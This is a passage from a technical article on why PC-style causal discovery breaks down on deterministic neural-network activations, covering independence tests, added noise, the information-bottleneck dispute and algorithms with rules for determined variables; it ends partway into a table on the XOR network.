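A smaller example shows why. Let X be a standard normal variable, H = ReLU(X) and Y = H. Given X, both H and Y are constant, so they are independent. Since ReLU(X) = X/2 + |X|/2, the best linear prediction of H from X is X/2 + 0.40, and the residual is |X|/2 − 0.40. This residual is the part of the ReLU that a straight line cannot fit. It has 27% of the variance of H and contains no noise. Y has the same residual, so a linear test finds a partial correlation of 1, and PC keeps the edge between H and Y.

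The edge between H and Y is real, so the linear test gives the right decision by accident, even though it is the wrong test for a nonlinear relation. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) counts a test result as erroneous if it disagrees with d-separation in the true graph, and lists linear tests on nonlinear relations among the sources of error. By that definition, the linear test's result is correct here, and a test that finds H and Y independent given X is in error, even though they are independent given X.

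The same accident also preserves false edges. Let K = ReLU(−X), which equals |X|/2 − X/2. H and K have no edge between them, and their common cause X d-separates them. But K has the same residual as H, so their linear partial correlation given X is again 1. The accident also doesn't settle the other two pairs in the first example. Because Y = H, conditioning on either one leaves the other with no residual, so the partial correlations of X – Y given H and of X – H given Y are both 0/0.

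The linear test does better if the last variable has noise. Let Z = H + N, with N an independent standard normal variable. PC with exact answers wrongly deletes the edge between H and Z in this chain. The partial correlation of H and Z given X is 0.29, again because of the misfit, and that of X and Z given H is zero. PC with Fisher z therefore recovers the correct skeleton, X – H – Z, from a large enough sample.

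The linear test needs covariance-faithfulness, the condition that partial correlations vanish only where the graph implies d-separation. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) shows that neither this condition nor ordinary faithfulness implies the other, and describes both as untestable. The chain X → H → Z is covariance-faithful but not faithful. The XOR network is neither, since X1 and H2 have zero partial correlation given H1 despite the arrow between them. A nonlinear activation function can therefore make a linear test work, depending on the weights and inputs.

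### Tests that count

For discrete data, the usual choice is the G² test or its close relative, the chi-squared test. Both divide the sample into groups with the same value z of the conditioning set, and compare the counts in each group with those expected under independence. Mabrouk and colleagues give the statistic as

G² = 2 Σ N_xyz · ln( N_xyz · N_z / (N_xz · N_yz) )

N_xyz is the number of samples with the values x, y and z, and the other counts are totals over the variables missing from their subscripts. If Z determines X, only one value of X occurs for each value of Z, so N_xz = N_z and N_xyz = N_yz. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 1, which makes every term zero, so G² is exactly zero for any sample and any causal graph. The chi-squared statistic is also zero, because the expected counts equal the observed ones.

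In the XOR network, a sample of 1,000 inputs in the expected proportions gives G² = 237 for H2 and Y without conditioning, which is very strong evidence of dependence. Conditioning on H1 reduces G² to 0 because H2 and Y are constant within each of the three groups defined by H1's value, which contain 360, 480 and 160 samples.

Computing a p-value from G² also requires the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent comparisons in the table. A group in which X is constant contributes none, so the total can be zero. When it is, the source code of Tigramite, a Python package for causal discovery in time series, sets it to 1, and the pcalg documentation on Quantargo describes the same minimum. A statistic of 0 with one degree of freedom has a p-value of 1, so PC deletes the edge without warning.

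Small groups have the same effect as determinism. If every group contains a single sample, all the counts in the formula are 1 and G² is again zero. Ten binary conditioning variables define 1,024 groups, so with 1,000 samples many groups hold one sample or none, even if every variable is noisy.

To use G² on continuous activations, researchers must first bin the values. Averin and colleagues point out that the test then applies to the binned variables, not the original ones. Two activations that X determines exactly can still vary together within one bin of X, so G² may find a dependence between them. Bin width can therefore determine whether the edge between them remains.

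### Kernel and regression tests

Other tests replace the linear prediction with a flexible one. The generalised covariance measure (GCM) predicts A from C and B from C with any regression method and multiplies the two residuals for each sample. Its statistic is √n times the mean of these products, divided by their standard deviation. The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) uses kernels, functions that measure how similar two samples are, to compare the residuals of many functions of A and B at once. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) shows that GCM is nearly a special case of KCI with simple kernels.

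If C determines A and the regression is perfect, the residuals of A are zero and the GCM statistic is 0/0. In practice the regression is slightly wrong, and on noiseless data the residual consists entirely of this error. The test then measures whether the errors for A and B are correlated. If A and B are ReLU units with kinks at the same value of C, a smooth regression misses both kinks, and the errors are correlated. GCM divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the errors, so very small errors can still produce a significant result.

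KCI usually uses kernel ridge regression, for which we can calculate the residual. The regression splits A into components, most of which range from smooth to rapidly varying functions of C. The residual keeps a fraction ε/(μ + ε) of each component, where μ is the component's eigenvalue and ε is the regularisation constant. Smooth components have large eigenvalues and almost disappear, while rapidly varying ones remain.

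The kernel's bandwidth, the distance in C over which two samples count as similar, sets the eigenvalues. If the bandwidth is very short, each sample resembles only itself, every eigenvalue is close to 1, and the residuals are scaled-down copies of A and B. GCM then gives nearly the same result as a test that does not condition on C. So on noiseless activations the result depends on ε and the bandwidth, two settings unrelated to the network.

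He et al. measured error rates when A and B are nearly deterministic functions of C. They drew C from a standard normal distribution and set A = cos(C) and B = exp(C), each with added noise of standard deviation 0.1, so C accounts for about 95% of the variance in A and 99.8% in B. They fitted the regressions to 200 or 1,000 samples, ran a test with a nominal type I error of 5% on 200 further samples, and repeated this 500 times. With 1,000 training samples, the error rate stayed near 5%. With 200, it rose sharply for some bandwidths of the kernel on C that weights the residuals. Choosing the bandwidth that makes the test most sensitive tended to select those values.

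In a second experiment, C had several coordinates. When the same coordinates governed both the predictable part of A and B and any dependence between their residuals, the type I error was 21%. With separate coordinates, it was 10%. All of these designs include some noise, but the formulas show what happens as it shrinks. The part of KCI that comes from real dependence is proportional to the fourth power of the noise level, so reducing the noise tenfold makes that part 10,000 times smaller, but the regression error doesn't shrink with it.

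Adding test samples without improving the regressions makes KCI more likely to report false dependence. As the number of test samples n grows, KCI's threshold falls in proportion to 1/n, while a fixed regression error adds a constant amount to the statistic. He and colleagues conclude that, with enough test samples, KCI almost surely finds dependence between independent variables unless the regressions improve as well. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) proposes a variant, SplitKCI, that reduces this bias but makes slightly more type II errors. He and colleagues consider it far from a solution.

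In the exact calculation for large networks, any two units are independent given a third that takes a different value on every prompt. Kernel tests can find them dependent, because a test would have to use every digit of the third unit's activation to detect the independence. He and colleagues describe a similar case, in which A and B depend on C only through its thirtieth decimal place. A and B are independent given C, but any practical test finds them dependent. Kernel tests treat prompts with nearly equal activations as alike and look for dependence among them. They may therefore keep many edges that PC with exact answers would delete, but which edges they keep depends on the bandwidth as well as on the network.

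### Relations that are almost exact

A small amount of noise makes the test statistics well defined, but detecting a dependence may still take a very large sample. In the linear chain X → Y → Z with Y = X + σN₁ and Z = Y + N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables, the partial correlation of Y and Z given X is σ/√(1 + σ²), which is roughly σ for small σ. To detect it 80% of the time at the 5% level, the Fisher z test needs about 790 samples if σ = 0.1, 78,500 if σ = 0.01 and 7.8 million if σ = 0.001. With fewer samples, PC will often delete the true edge Y – Z, as it does under exact determinism.

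For discrete data, the test result depends on the number of exceptions to the rule in the sample. If Y equals X except in one case in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no exceptions, in which case G² for Y and Z given X is exactly zero. In a sample of 10,000, that chance is about 1 in 20,000.

*CasualSynth* (2026) reports a likely instance from the ALARM patient-monitoring network, a standard benchmark. With 1,000 samples, a 5% threshold and at most four conditioning variables, PC recovered 27 of the variables without error but missed one true edge at a variable for lung ventilation. The paper attributes this miss to a nearly deterministic probability table, but does not vary the noise level to check that explanation.

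Deleting a true edge in this way can leave a false one elsewhere, as other wrong deletions can. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) gives an example with unfaithful independences in which a false edge remains even with an infinite sample.

Weak dependences are also common without near-determinism. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, generated 90 datasets from five-variable graphs, using small random neural networks as the functions and adding Gaussian noise to every variable. They compared all possible graphs by a likelihood score instead of testing independences. Even with 8,000 samples, almost 25% of the edges were wrong on average, and the method recovered only 35 of the 90 graphs. The method needed more samples for datasets whose weakest dependences were smaller. These results show how hard causal discovery is when every variable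 has its own noise, though they are not error rates for PC.

### Recognising a degenerate result

The condition number of the correlation matrix, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, reveals linear determinism. For the XOR network it is infinite in exact arithmetic and around 10¹⁶ or more on a computer. *Compute Partial Correlation from Correlation Matrix* lists a function for this check, rank.condition, in the R package corpcor. The check has to come before any regularisation. Adding 10⁻⁸ to the diagonal lowers the network's condition number to about 270 million, and according to the package description at ETH Zurich, corpcor's shrinkage estimator always returns a well-conditioned matrix.

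The condition number does not reveal nonlinear determinism. For X and ReLU(X), with X standard normal, it is only 13, although X determines ReLU(X) completely. A better check is to predict each variable from the conditioning set with a flexible regression and measure the residual variance on new samples. As the training set grows, this variance levels off if the residual is noise but keeps falling towards zero if it is misfit. For discrete data, G² = 0 with a p-value of exactly 1 is suspicious, because sampling variation almost always makes the statistic positive. Mabrouk and colleagues' conditional-entropy check detects determined variables directly.

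Another check is to recompute the activations at higher numerical precision. The half-precision format, which uses 16 bits per number, stores the whole numbers in the XOR network exactly, but it rounds most activations of a trained network by up to about 0.05%. If one activation is an exact linear combination of others, the rounded values may no longer satisfy that relation. The matrix is then invertible, but a partial correlation that should be 0/0 depends on rounding errors. Using 32 or 64 bits can change such a value completely, but it barely changes a partial correlation of 0.3 that comes from real noise.

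Researchers can also check whether rounding affects the tests by shuffling the columns of the data file, which changes the order in which the computer adds and multiplies the same numbers. The original PC algorithm may return a different graph even if every test result stays the same, but PC-stable will return the same skeleton. If the PC-stable skeleton changes, rounding is determining some of the test results.

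## Randomness from inputs, coarser variables and added noise

An independence test needs both variables to vary when the conditioning set is held fixed. In a noiseless network, that variation can come from parts of the input that the conditioning set does not determine, or from information that coarser variables omit. Researchers can also create it by adding noise.

### Inputs as the source of randomness

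If the input has k independent components and a researcher records more than k variables, there are fewer sources of randomness than variables. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) note in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* that work on linear models almost always excludes this case by assuming that every variable has its own source of randomness, a noise term with nonzero variance that directly affects no other variable.

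In a linear network, every unit is a weighted sum of the input components, so each unit added to the conditioning set fixes at most one more combination of them. If the input has k components, any k units with linearly independent sums determine the whole network, which makes every pair of units independent given those k. Conditioning can therefore reveal something about the wiring only if it leaves part of the input undetermined. Even then, a conditioning set that contains all of a unit's parents determines that unit and reveals nothing about its connections, and PC's guarantee relies on such sets.

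Some conditional independence tests are still informative when variables are determined by others. Let P, Q and R be independent standard normal inputs, and let A = P + Q and B = P + R. The five variables have only three sources of randomness, and A and B are determined by the inputs, yet PC recovers the graph when given exact independence test results. It first deletes the edges between the five pairs that are unconditionally independent, then deletes A – B because A and B are independent given P. The four remaining edges are the true ones, and PC directs them correctly as Q → A ← P → B ← R. The test of A and B given P is informative because both still vary when P is fixed, A through Q and B through R.

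This distribution is not faithful either. B and R together determine P, so P and A are independent given {B, R} despite the edge between them. PC never runs that test, because it removes R's edges to P and A before it starts conditioning on two variables at once.

Suppose we add one more unit, C = A + 2B, and with it the edges A → C and B → C. PC-stable now keeps only two of the six true edges, Q – A and R – B. It deletes P – A given {B, C} and A – C given {P, Q} because each of these sets determines A. Similarly, it deletes P – B and B – C given sets that determine B.

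C also equals 3P + Q + 2R, so a unit that received the inputs directly would produce the same numbers, and no better choice of tests would settle how C is connected. Yang and colleagues address this kind of ambiguity by looking for sources that enter the system through only one of the candidate causes. They first estimate how each variable mixes the sources, which is possible if, for example, the sources are non-Gaussian. In the example, A and B receive no source of their own, so this method can't determine how C is connected either.

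Yang and colleagues also weaken the distinct-source assumption, requiring only that every effect contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. The example above meets this requirement, but a fully connected network does not. Each unit in its first hidden layer depends on every input, so a unit in the second layer contains no source that its parents lack. The XOR network does not meet it either, because H1 and Y both depend only on X1 and X2.

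The informative independences therefore mostly concern which inputs reach which units. Two units that depend on separate inputs are independent, and two units that share some inputs become independent once the shared inputs are known, provided each also has an input of its own. A convolutional layer, in which each unit receives a small patch of an image, can produce many such independences.

### Correlated inputs as common causes

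The patches of a real image are not independent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat this dependence as the result of a hidden common cause, not of one pixel influencing another, because someone with a paintbrush could colour one part of the picture without changing the pixels next to it. Since the pixels are dependent, two units that take input from neighbouring patches are also dependent, even if the units are not connected and share no input pixels.

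PC keeps a false edge between these units if the researcher has not recorded the pixels. If the researcher has recorded them, PC can delete the edge, but only by conditioning on a patch that determines one of the units. PC would delete a true edge in the same way.

Correlation between inputs also reduces how much one input still varies after conditioning on the others. If two pixels have a correlation of 0.9, a linear prediction of one from the other leaves 19% of its variance unexplained. At a correlation of 0.99, it leaves about 2%. An image with thousands of pixels may therefore contain far fewer sources of randomness that are large enough to use.

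In text, too, tokens at different positions are dependent before the network processes them, because the topic and grammar of a sentence influence many of its words. In text that a language model has itself generated, earlier tokens also cause later ones.

Researchers control the inputs, so they can remove these common causes by drawing each pixel or token independently. This makes the independences easier to interpret, but the network then receives noise images or random strings. Units that respond to edges or phrases may hardly be active on such inputs, in which case the graph describes behaviour that researchers did not set out to explain.

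### Leaving variables out

Recording fewer variables can remove determinism from the tests. If a researcher records only X1, X2 and Y from the XOR network, PC with exact answers deletes X1 – X2 and keeps the other two edges, because X1 and Y remain dependent given X2. It returns X1 → Y ← X2, which correctly summarizes how the inputs affect the output but does not show how the network computes Y. Recording H1 or H2 instead of Y works equally well. The failures begin when the data include several of the units that the inputs determine.

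Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, applied this idea to image classifiers. Their variables were a set of features that people can recognise in an image, such as the shape of a bird's wing, plus the network's prediction. They used FCI, an extension of PC that allows hidden common causes. Its output contains three kinds of edge that matter here:

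- A → B, if A influences B;
- A ↔ B, if a hidden common cause connects them and neither influences the other;
- A ∘→ B, if A may influence B but the data do not rule out a hidden common cause.

The only causal knowledge they imposed was that the prediction does not influence the features. They also assumed that no feature determines another.

The prediction is an exact function of the pixels, so Sani and colleagues needed another source of noise. They approximated the prediction as g(Z₁, …, Zₛ, ε), where the Z's are features and ε is an independent error. Each feature is in turn a function of the pixels with its own error. Disagreement between annotators could make the features random, but ε stands for whatever the network uses from the image that the features miss, and this need not be independent of the features. If the network uses the background, and seabirds mostly appear in front of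 water, then ε is related to wing shape. FCI can represent some of this dependence as a hidden common cause. Sani and colleagues point out that there is no confounding at the level of pixels, because the image determines the prediction.

The researchers first tried the method on 5,000 synthetic images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles each made a target response more likely. Circles and horizontal bars also made rectangles more likely, so rectangles were associated with the response without causing it. The researchers trained ResNet18, a standard image network, to predict the response, and it was right on 81% of 2,000 held-out images. They then withheld the circles from FCI to imitate an incomplete list of features. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction and connected rectangles to it only through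 a hidden common cause.

Under their equations, the best possible rule is to predict a response whenever the image contains a vertical bar or a circle, which is right 81.4% of the time. The network's accuracy was almost the same, so its predictions were probably close to an exact function of those two features. The prediction therefore looked noisy because the circles were left out. Including them would have done little harm in this case, because the prediction has no effects of its own and neither feature alone determines it. Adding a second determined variable, such as a hidden unit, would have brought back the problems of the XOR network.

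For the bird experiment, Sani and colleagues trained ResNet18 on photographs in nine groups of species, and it classified 86.57% of the test images correctly. The photographs came with 312 yes-or-no attributes, which the researchers merged into 26, mainly to avoid combinations with too few examples. Merging also removes deterministic relations between attributes. For example, four attributes recorded whether a bird's back was solid, spotted, striped or multi-coloured. If a back has only one of these patterns, a yes for one attribute implies a no for the other three. The researchers then ran FCI with a chi-squared test on 50 resampled datasets. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were the possible causes of the prediction that were most stable across these datasets.

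The X-ray experiment used 120 images with pneumonia and 119 without. FCI most often selected three findings as possible causes of the prediction: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion. The choice of images is a problem because the researchers took the controls from X-rays whose reports listed "no findings", so all seven findings should be absent from every control. Any image with a finding is therefore a pneumonia image, and a network that recognises pneumonia by other means would still make predictions associated with the findings.

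Neither experiment on real images has a known correct graph. The researchers suggest checking the results by editing images, for instance by adding an effusion to an X-ray and seeing whether the prediction changes. They also looked for ways to extract the features automatically, but found none suitable. They warn that automatically extracted features may be deterministically related and that someone may have to select among them first.

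### Attention as a structural model

In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) found something inside the network that can substitute for noise. Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers mix information between tokens. For n tokens, an attention layer computes an n × n matrix **A** of weights and a matrix **V** with one row per token, called the token's value vector. Its output is **Z** = **AV**, so each token's output is a weighted average of the value vectors.

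A linear structural causal model has a similar form. If the matrix **G** contains the direct effects and **Λ** scales the noise U, the model is

X = **G**X + **Λ**U, and therefore X = (**I** − **G**)⁻¹**Λ**U

Rohekar and colleagues match **A** with (**I** − **G**)⁻¹**Λ**, which contains the total effects along all directed paths, and match the value vectors with the noise. This gives as many noise sources as tokens. If **A** is invertible, no token's output is an exact linear function of the others, and the partial correlations are well defined.

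The researchers treat **AA**ᵀ as the covariance of the tokens' outputs in the deepest attention layer and compute partial correlations from it. A constraint-based algorithm then uses these partial correlations in place of statistics from a dataset. This produces a separate graph for each input sequence from a single pass through the network. The graph's nodes are the sequence's tokens, so it doesn't show how the network's units affect each other.

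The covariance equals **AA**ᵀ only if the value vectors of different tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The paper derives this formula from the central limit theorem, but the theorem describes the shape of a sum's distribution and does not remove correlations. Related words often have similar value vectors, and earlier attention layers have already mixed them. For example, suppose two tokens have attention weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). The formula gives their outputs a correlation of 0.78, but if the value vectors have a correlation of 0.5, the true correlation is 0.91.

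Another difficulty is that BERT, the language model in their experiments, assigns every pair of tokens a positive attention weight. All entries of **AA**ᵀ are therefore positive, so no two tokens are exactly uncorrelated. The threshold alone determines whether the algorithm deletes an edge before it conditions on anything.

The experiments used the graphs to find a small set of tokens whose removal changes the prediction. On film reviews of 60 tokens, the method needed to remove 3.5 tokens on average, compared with 13.1 and 6.4 for two searches guided directly by the attention weights. In one negative review, it selected "bad" and "but", while the other searches selected "bad" together with "pizza" or "cinema". In a film recommender, its sets were smaller than those of the simpler attention-based search in about 25% of sessions and larger in about 10%. These results show that the graph is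 a useful guide for the search, but they do not test whether its edges are correct, since a graph with many wrong edges could still rank the influential words highly.

### Graphs of learned features

The features of a sparse autoencoder look like good candidates for coarser variables, because each is zero on most inputs and carries little information about the other features. Recent graphs of such features use criteria other than independence. Meherab and colleagues fitted a penalised linear model, and *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* linked features that are active together.

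Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, learn the graph and the features together. An arrow in their graph runs from a broad feature to a more specific one, such as from "dog" to "poodle", and a feature may have several parents. A set of parents must meet two main conditions:

- the parents are all active on most inputs where the child is active, and together they resemble its contribution to the layer's activations;
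- adding the child to the parents makes the reconstruction of those activations more accurate.

The method alternates between choosing parents and retraining the features until both stop changing. Shen and colleagues report that it recovered every parent set in a toy model with a known structure, and that in a real language model its features had stronger effects when switched on or off.

Their arrows have a different meaning from those of a causal graph. If "dog" is active whenever "poodle" is, inputs with poodles provide no information to an independence test that conditions on "poodle", because "dog" never varies on them. Shen and colleagues' method counts the same inputs as evidence for an arrow. The relation between "poodle" and "dog" is also one of meaning, not influence, because both features come from the same layer. Sparse features may therefore still nearly determine one another,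 for example in the hierarchies that make a feature dictionary readable.

### Noise in the forward pass

Noise added to an activation during the forward pass, and passed on to later units, is process noise. It gives each unit the distinct source that PC needs. Take a chain of three variables, where e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal variables:

H = aX + σ₁e₁, and Y = bH + σ₂e₂

Given X, the only variation left in H is σ₁e₁. The variation left in Y is bσ₁e₁ + σ₂e₂, because Y receives the noise of H as well as its own. The covariance of these remainders is bσ₁², and dividing by their standard deviations gives the partial correlation of H and Y given X:

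bσ₁ / √(b²σ₁² + σ₂²)

With b = 1 and equal noise this is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The value depends on the ratio of the two noise levels, not their size, so noise of one part in a million works as well as one part in ten, as long as rounding does not destroy it. About 15 samples are enough for the Fisher z test to detect the dependence 80% of the time at the 5% level. The false edge X – Y disappears because Y given H varies only through e₂, which is independent of X. PC therefore recovers the chain.

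Equal noise matters because the test needed millions of samples in the nearly exact chain discussed earlier, where the middle variable had very little noise and the last had a lot.

The XOR network is harder because added noise does not help all of its edges equally. Suppose we add independent noise with standard deviation σ to H1, H2 and Y, and Y receives the noisy values of H1 and H2. The edge between H2 and Y becomes easy to detect even for small σ, because the noise in H2 still affects Y given H1. The edges from the inputs to H2 do not benefit in the same way. When σ is small, we can still tell from H1 how many inputs are 1, and that number determines H2 except for H2's own noise, which is independent of X1.

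Every true edge now has a nonzero partial correlation in each Fisher z test that PC-stable runs, so a large enough sample gives the correct graph. The weakest dependence is between X1 and H2 given H1 and Y. The sample sizes below again give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level.

| Noise σ | Noisy output on the wrong side of 0.5 | X1 and H2 given H1 and Y | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
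| 0.01 | almost never | 0.000005 | about 300 billion |
| 0.1 | 2% of inputs | 0.004 | about 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 34% of inputs | 0.057 | about 2,400 |

Noise large enough to make the edge detectable in a few thousand samples stops the network from computing XOR reliably. At low noise, a flexible test does worse than the linear one. When σ is 0.1, rounding H1 to the nearest whole number gives the correct count of ones for all but about one in two million inputs. A test that learns this step function will find X1 and H2 independent given H1.

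Larger networks may tolerate moderate noise better, particularly if they train with it. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) trained four-layer networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, with Gaussian noise on every hidden unit. The networks averaged 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5. At low noise, their internal representations also resembled those of the noiseless network. Dropout lowered the errors to 39.

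These networks had learned to work with noise, so the results do not show how an existing network reacts to noise added afterwards. In either case, the graph describes the noisy network. For example, a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every input contributes nothing to normal operation, but noise added after the ReLU passes to every unit it feeds into, and PC finds edges that the original network never uses. Adding the noise before the ReLU avoids this, but a unit far below its threshold then blocks the noise and remains constant.

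Some networks include noise by design, so a graph of the noisy version describes the network people use. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a classifier that computes a mean and a covariance from each image, then draws its internal representation from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance. If the covariance matrix has nonzero off-diagonal entries, the noise terms of different units are dependent and have the same effect as another hidden common cause.

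A researcher can also run a network many times on one input, with fresh noise each time. This removes the correlations between pixels or tokens, because the input no longer varies. The resulting graph holds only near that input. For example, if the researcher also adds small noise to the inputs of the XOR network, the noise in X1 reaches H2 when both bits are 1 but not when both are 0, because H2 is then too far below its threshold.

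### Noise in the recording

Adding noise to the saved activations is easier, since it needs no access to the running network. It makes the covariance matrix invertible and removes the error messages, but it does not make the independence tests reliable.

Suppose X, H and Y are exactly equal and have variance 1, as in a chain where each unit copies the previous one. Record each with independent noise of variance t². Any two recorded variables have covariance 1 and variance 1 + t², so their correlation is r = 1/(1 + t²). Since all three correlations are equal, the formula for partial correlation reduces to

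(r − r²) / (1 − r²) = r / (1 + r) = 1 / (2 + t²)

The result is close to 0.5 for small t, never reaches zero, and is the same for all three pairs, so PC keeps all three edges, including the false edge X – Y. About 30 samples are usually enough for PC to make this mistake. It happens because the recorded value of H only approximates the shared value, and the recorded values of X and Y both contain further information about it. With process noise, by contrast, H itself carries everything that X passes on to Y.

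Process noise therefore needs accurate recording. If each copying step adds noise with standard deviation σ and each recording adds noise with standard deviation t, both small compared with the variation in X, the partial correlation of X and Y given H is approximately

t² / (σ² + 2t²)

It should be zero, but it is 0.33 when t equals σ and about 0.01 when t is a tenth of σ. A test would usually need about 80,000 samples to detect the smaller value. Rounding the saved activations to 16 bits has a similar effect to recording noise, so a researcher who adds very small noise to the forward pass and then saves the results in half precision may lose the benefit of the added noise.

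### The dispute over mutual information

Researchers met the same problem in the late 2010s when they tried to measure how much information each layer keeps about the input. Mutual information, I(X; T), is how much knowing the layer's activations T reduces uncertainty about the input X. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby claimed in 2017 that it falls during much of training, and that this compression explains why networks perform well on new data. Andrew Saxe and co-authors disputed the claim in 2018 with counterexamples.

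Goldfeld and colleagues showed that, in the networks used for these plots, the true mutual information I(X; T) could not have changed as plotted. If the input is continuous and the network is deterministic with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, I(X; T) is infinite. If the input takes finitely many values, each one almost always produces different activations, so T identifies X and I(X; T) equals the entropy of the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so I(X; T) was constant at ln 4096, or about 8.3 nats. A unit that takes a different value on every prompt identifies the prompt in the same way, so any two other units are independent given that unit.

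The published curves varied because the researchers had sorted the activations into bins. Binning makes nearby activations indistinguishable, as recording noise does. Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the curves with different bin widths and got a flat line near 8.3 with narrow bins and curves that rose and fell with wide ones. According to Lan and Barner's *A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning for Improving The Information Theoretic Interpretability* (2020), Saxe and co-authors instead used kernel density estimation, which replaces each activation with a small bell curve whose width the researcher chooses.

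To obtain a quantity that depends on the network, Goldfeld and colleagues put the noise into the forward pass:

T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_ℓ₋₁) + Z_ℓ

Here f_ℓ is the usual computation of layer ℓ, and Z_ℓ is independent Gaussian noise with the same variance on every unit. The mutual information is then finite and varies with the weights. It still depends on the noise level, but the noise is now part of the network, and its level affects the network's accuracy.

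Estimating it took a lot of computation. For one plot, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples to reach an error of about 10% of the vertical scale. They used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the result.

Lan and Barner objected that all these estimates need independent samples, whereas activations are correlated. In a network trained on MNIST, they found that the activations for two images of the same digit become more alike in later layers. But correlation across a layer's units does not show that the samples are dependent. If the images are drawn independently, applying the same function to each gives independent activations. The activations for two images can still be similar because some units are usually high and others usually low.

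The increasing similarity that Lan and Barner observed fits Goldfeld and colleagues' explanation of compression. In the noisy networks, mutual information fell when the activations for inputs of the same class moved so close together that the noise made them indistinguishable. For a unit with four equally likely inputs, the mutual information is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 while all four can be distinguished despite the noise. If training moves three of them to nearly the same activation, it falls to about 0.56. Goldfeld and colleagues also found this clustering in deterministic networks and concluded that the binned curves had been measuring clustering. They also reported evidence that compression may not be what makes networks perform well on new data.

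## Constraint-based algorithms with rules for determined variables

Another response to determinism is to change the algorithm rather than the data. Since the 1990s, several groups have written variants of PC or similar methods that recognise determined variables and treat them specially. Most intended them for datasets in which nearly every variable has noise and a few are functions of others, such as a medical survey that records weight, height and body mass index.

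### Deleting determined variables first

The simplest rule is to remove determined variables before the search begins. Peter Spirtes, Richard Scheines and co-authors suggested this in the 1996 manual for the program Tetrad, on the grounds that such variables only repeat information. In the medical survey, this rule would delete the body mass index.

Mabrouk and colleagues object to deleting determined variables because such a variable may separate other variables. If X = f(Y, Z) and X influences T, then Y and Z affect T only through X, and a graph without X cannot express this. Deleting X can also make the tests much harder. Suppose X is the XOR of k binary variables, and W depends on X and on r further binary variables. A test of W against X needs a table with 2^(r+2) cells, but without X the table must include all k variables, which takes 2^(k+r+1) cells. For k = 8 and r = 2, that is 2,048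 cells instead of 16.

It may also be unclear which variables to delete. In the XOR network, the inputs determine H1, H2 and Y, but X2 and Y also determine X1. Repeatedly deleting variables that the remaining ones determine always leaves one of five pairs: the two inputs, or either input with H1 or Y. The two inputs have no edge between them, but each of the other pairs has one. Someone who knows the direction of the computation would keep the inputs and delete every unit the analysis was meant to explain. With 50 language-model units that each take a different value on every prompt, only one unit would remain.

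### Ignoring the tests that determinism spoils

The alternative is to keep all the variables and discard the misleading tests. Clark Glymour proposed a procedure of this kind in 2007, in the chapter that also gives his two conditions for violations of faithfulness. Li and colleagues describe the procedure as a heuristic that conditions on only some of the variables.

Tetrad includes a version of it called PCD, short for "PC for deterministic relations". According to the manual page Tetrad's *PCD*, the program looks for exact and nearly exact relations, skips the tests they would make unreliable, and then directs the edges in the usual way. The page does not specify how the program detects these relations, and it warns that subtle ones can still cause errors.

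The page also gives an unusual explanation of the problem, that PC keeps too many edges because a variable and a function of it are never independent. With exact independences, that premise is false, since H2 is a function of H1 but is independent of it given the inputs. PC can still keep too many edges when software replaces an undefined partial correlation with a large value, as the pseudoinverse did for H1 and H2.

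In 2006, Luo, in *Learning Bayesian Networks in Semi-deterministic Systems*, set out precisely which tests to ignore. The rule modifies IC, a relative of PC that considers every possible conditioning set:

- delete the edge between V and W only if some set S makes them independent and S determines neither V nor W;
- use only such sets to identify colliders.

This solves the example of the exam mark, the pass and the college place. The mark determines whether the candidate passed, so the algorithm ignores the test of independence between pass and place given the mark, and keeps the true edge between them. It still removes the edge between mark and place, because passing determines neither the mark nor the lottery result.

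Luo tried the rule on 9,998 records of a simulated robot that moves around an 8 × 8 board looking for food. The twelve variables were the robot's two coordinates, its action and the food, each recorded at three successive times. The robot's position and action at one time determine its next position. PC left the food variables at the second and third times unconnected. The modified algorithm restored their edges to the robot's coordinates and returned the expected graph.

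Yang and colleagues complain that most work of this kind does not discuss which structures the algorithms can identify. Luo does give a condition, which is that every pair of variables without an edge must have a d-separating set that determines neither of them. In his example of a failure, the season influences both rain and a sprinkler, and a pavement is wet exactly when it rains or the sprinkler runs. Any set that d-separates season from wetness must include rain and sprinkler, which together determine wetness. The data look the same whether or not season also affects wetness directly, and the rule keeps the edge between season and wetness.

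Even when the condition holds, the collider step can orient edges incorrectly. In the earlier example, A determines B, and B is a common cause of C and D. If several values of A give the same value of B, the rule finds the correct skeleton. But C and D are independent given A, and A determines neither of them, so {A} counts as a valid separating set that omits B. The algorithm therefore makes B a collider, C → B ← D, and then directs the remaining edge as B → A, so all three arrows are backwards. The proof behind the rule assumes that an independence must be a d-separation if the conditioning set determines neither variable, which is false in Glymour's case of a determined separator. Checking whether the separating set determines B, as well as whether it contains B, would prevent the error.

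### The XOR network without the spoiled tests

In the XOR network, each pair of variables has eight possible conditioning sets, drawn from the other three variables. Luo's rule allows only sets that determine neither variable in the pair.

| Pair | True edge? | Usable sets out of 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
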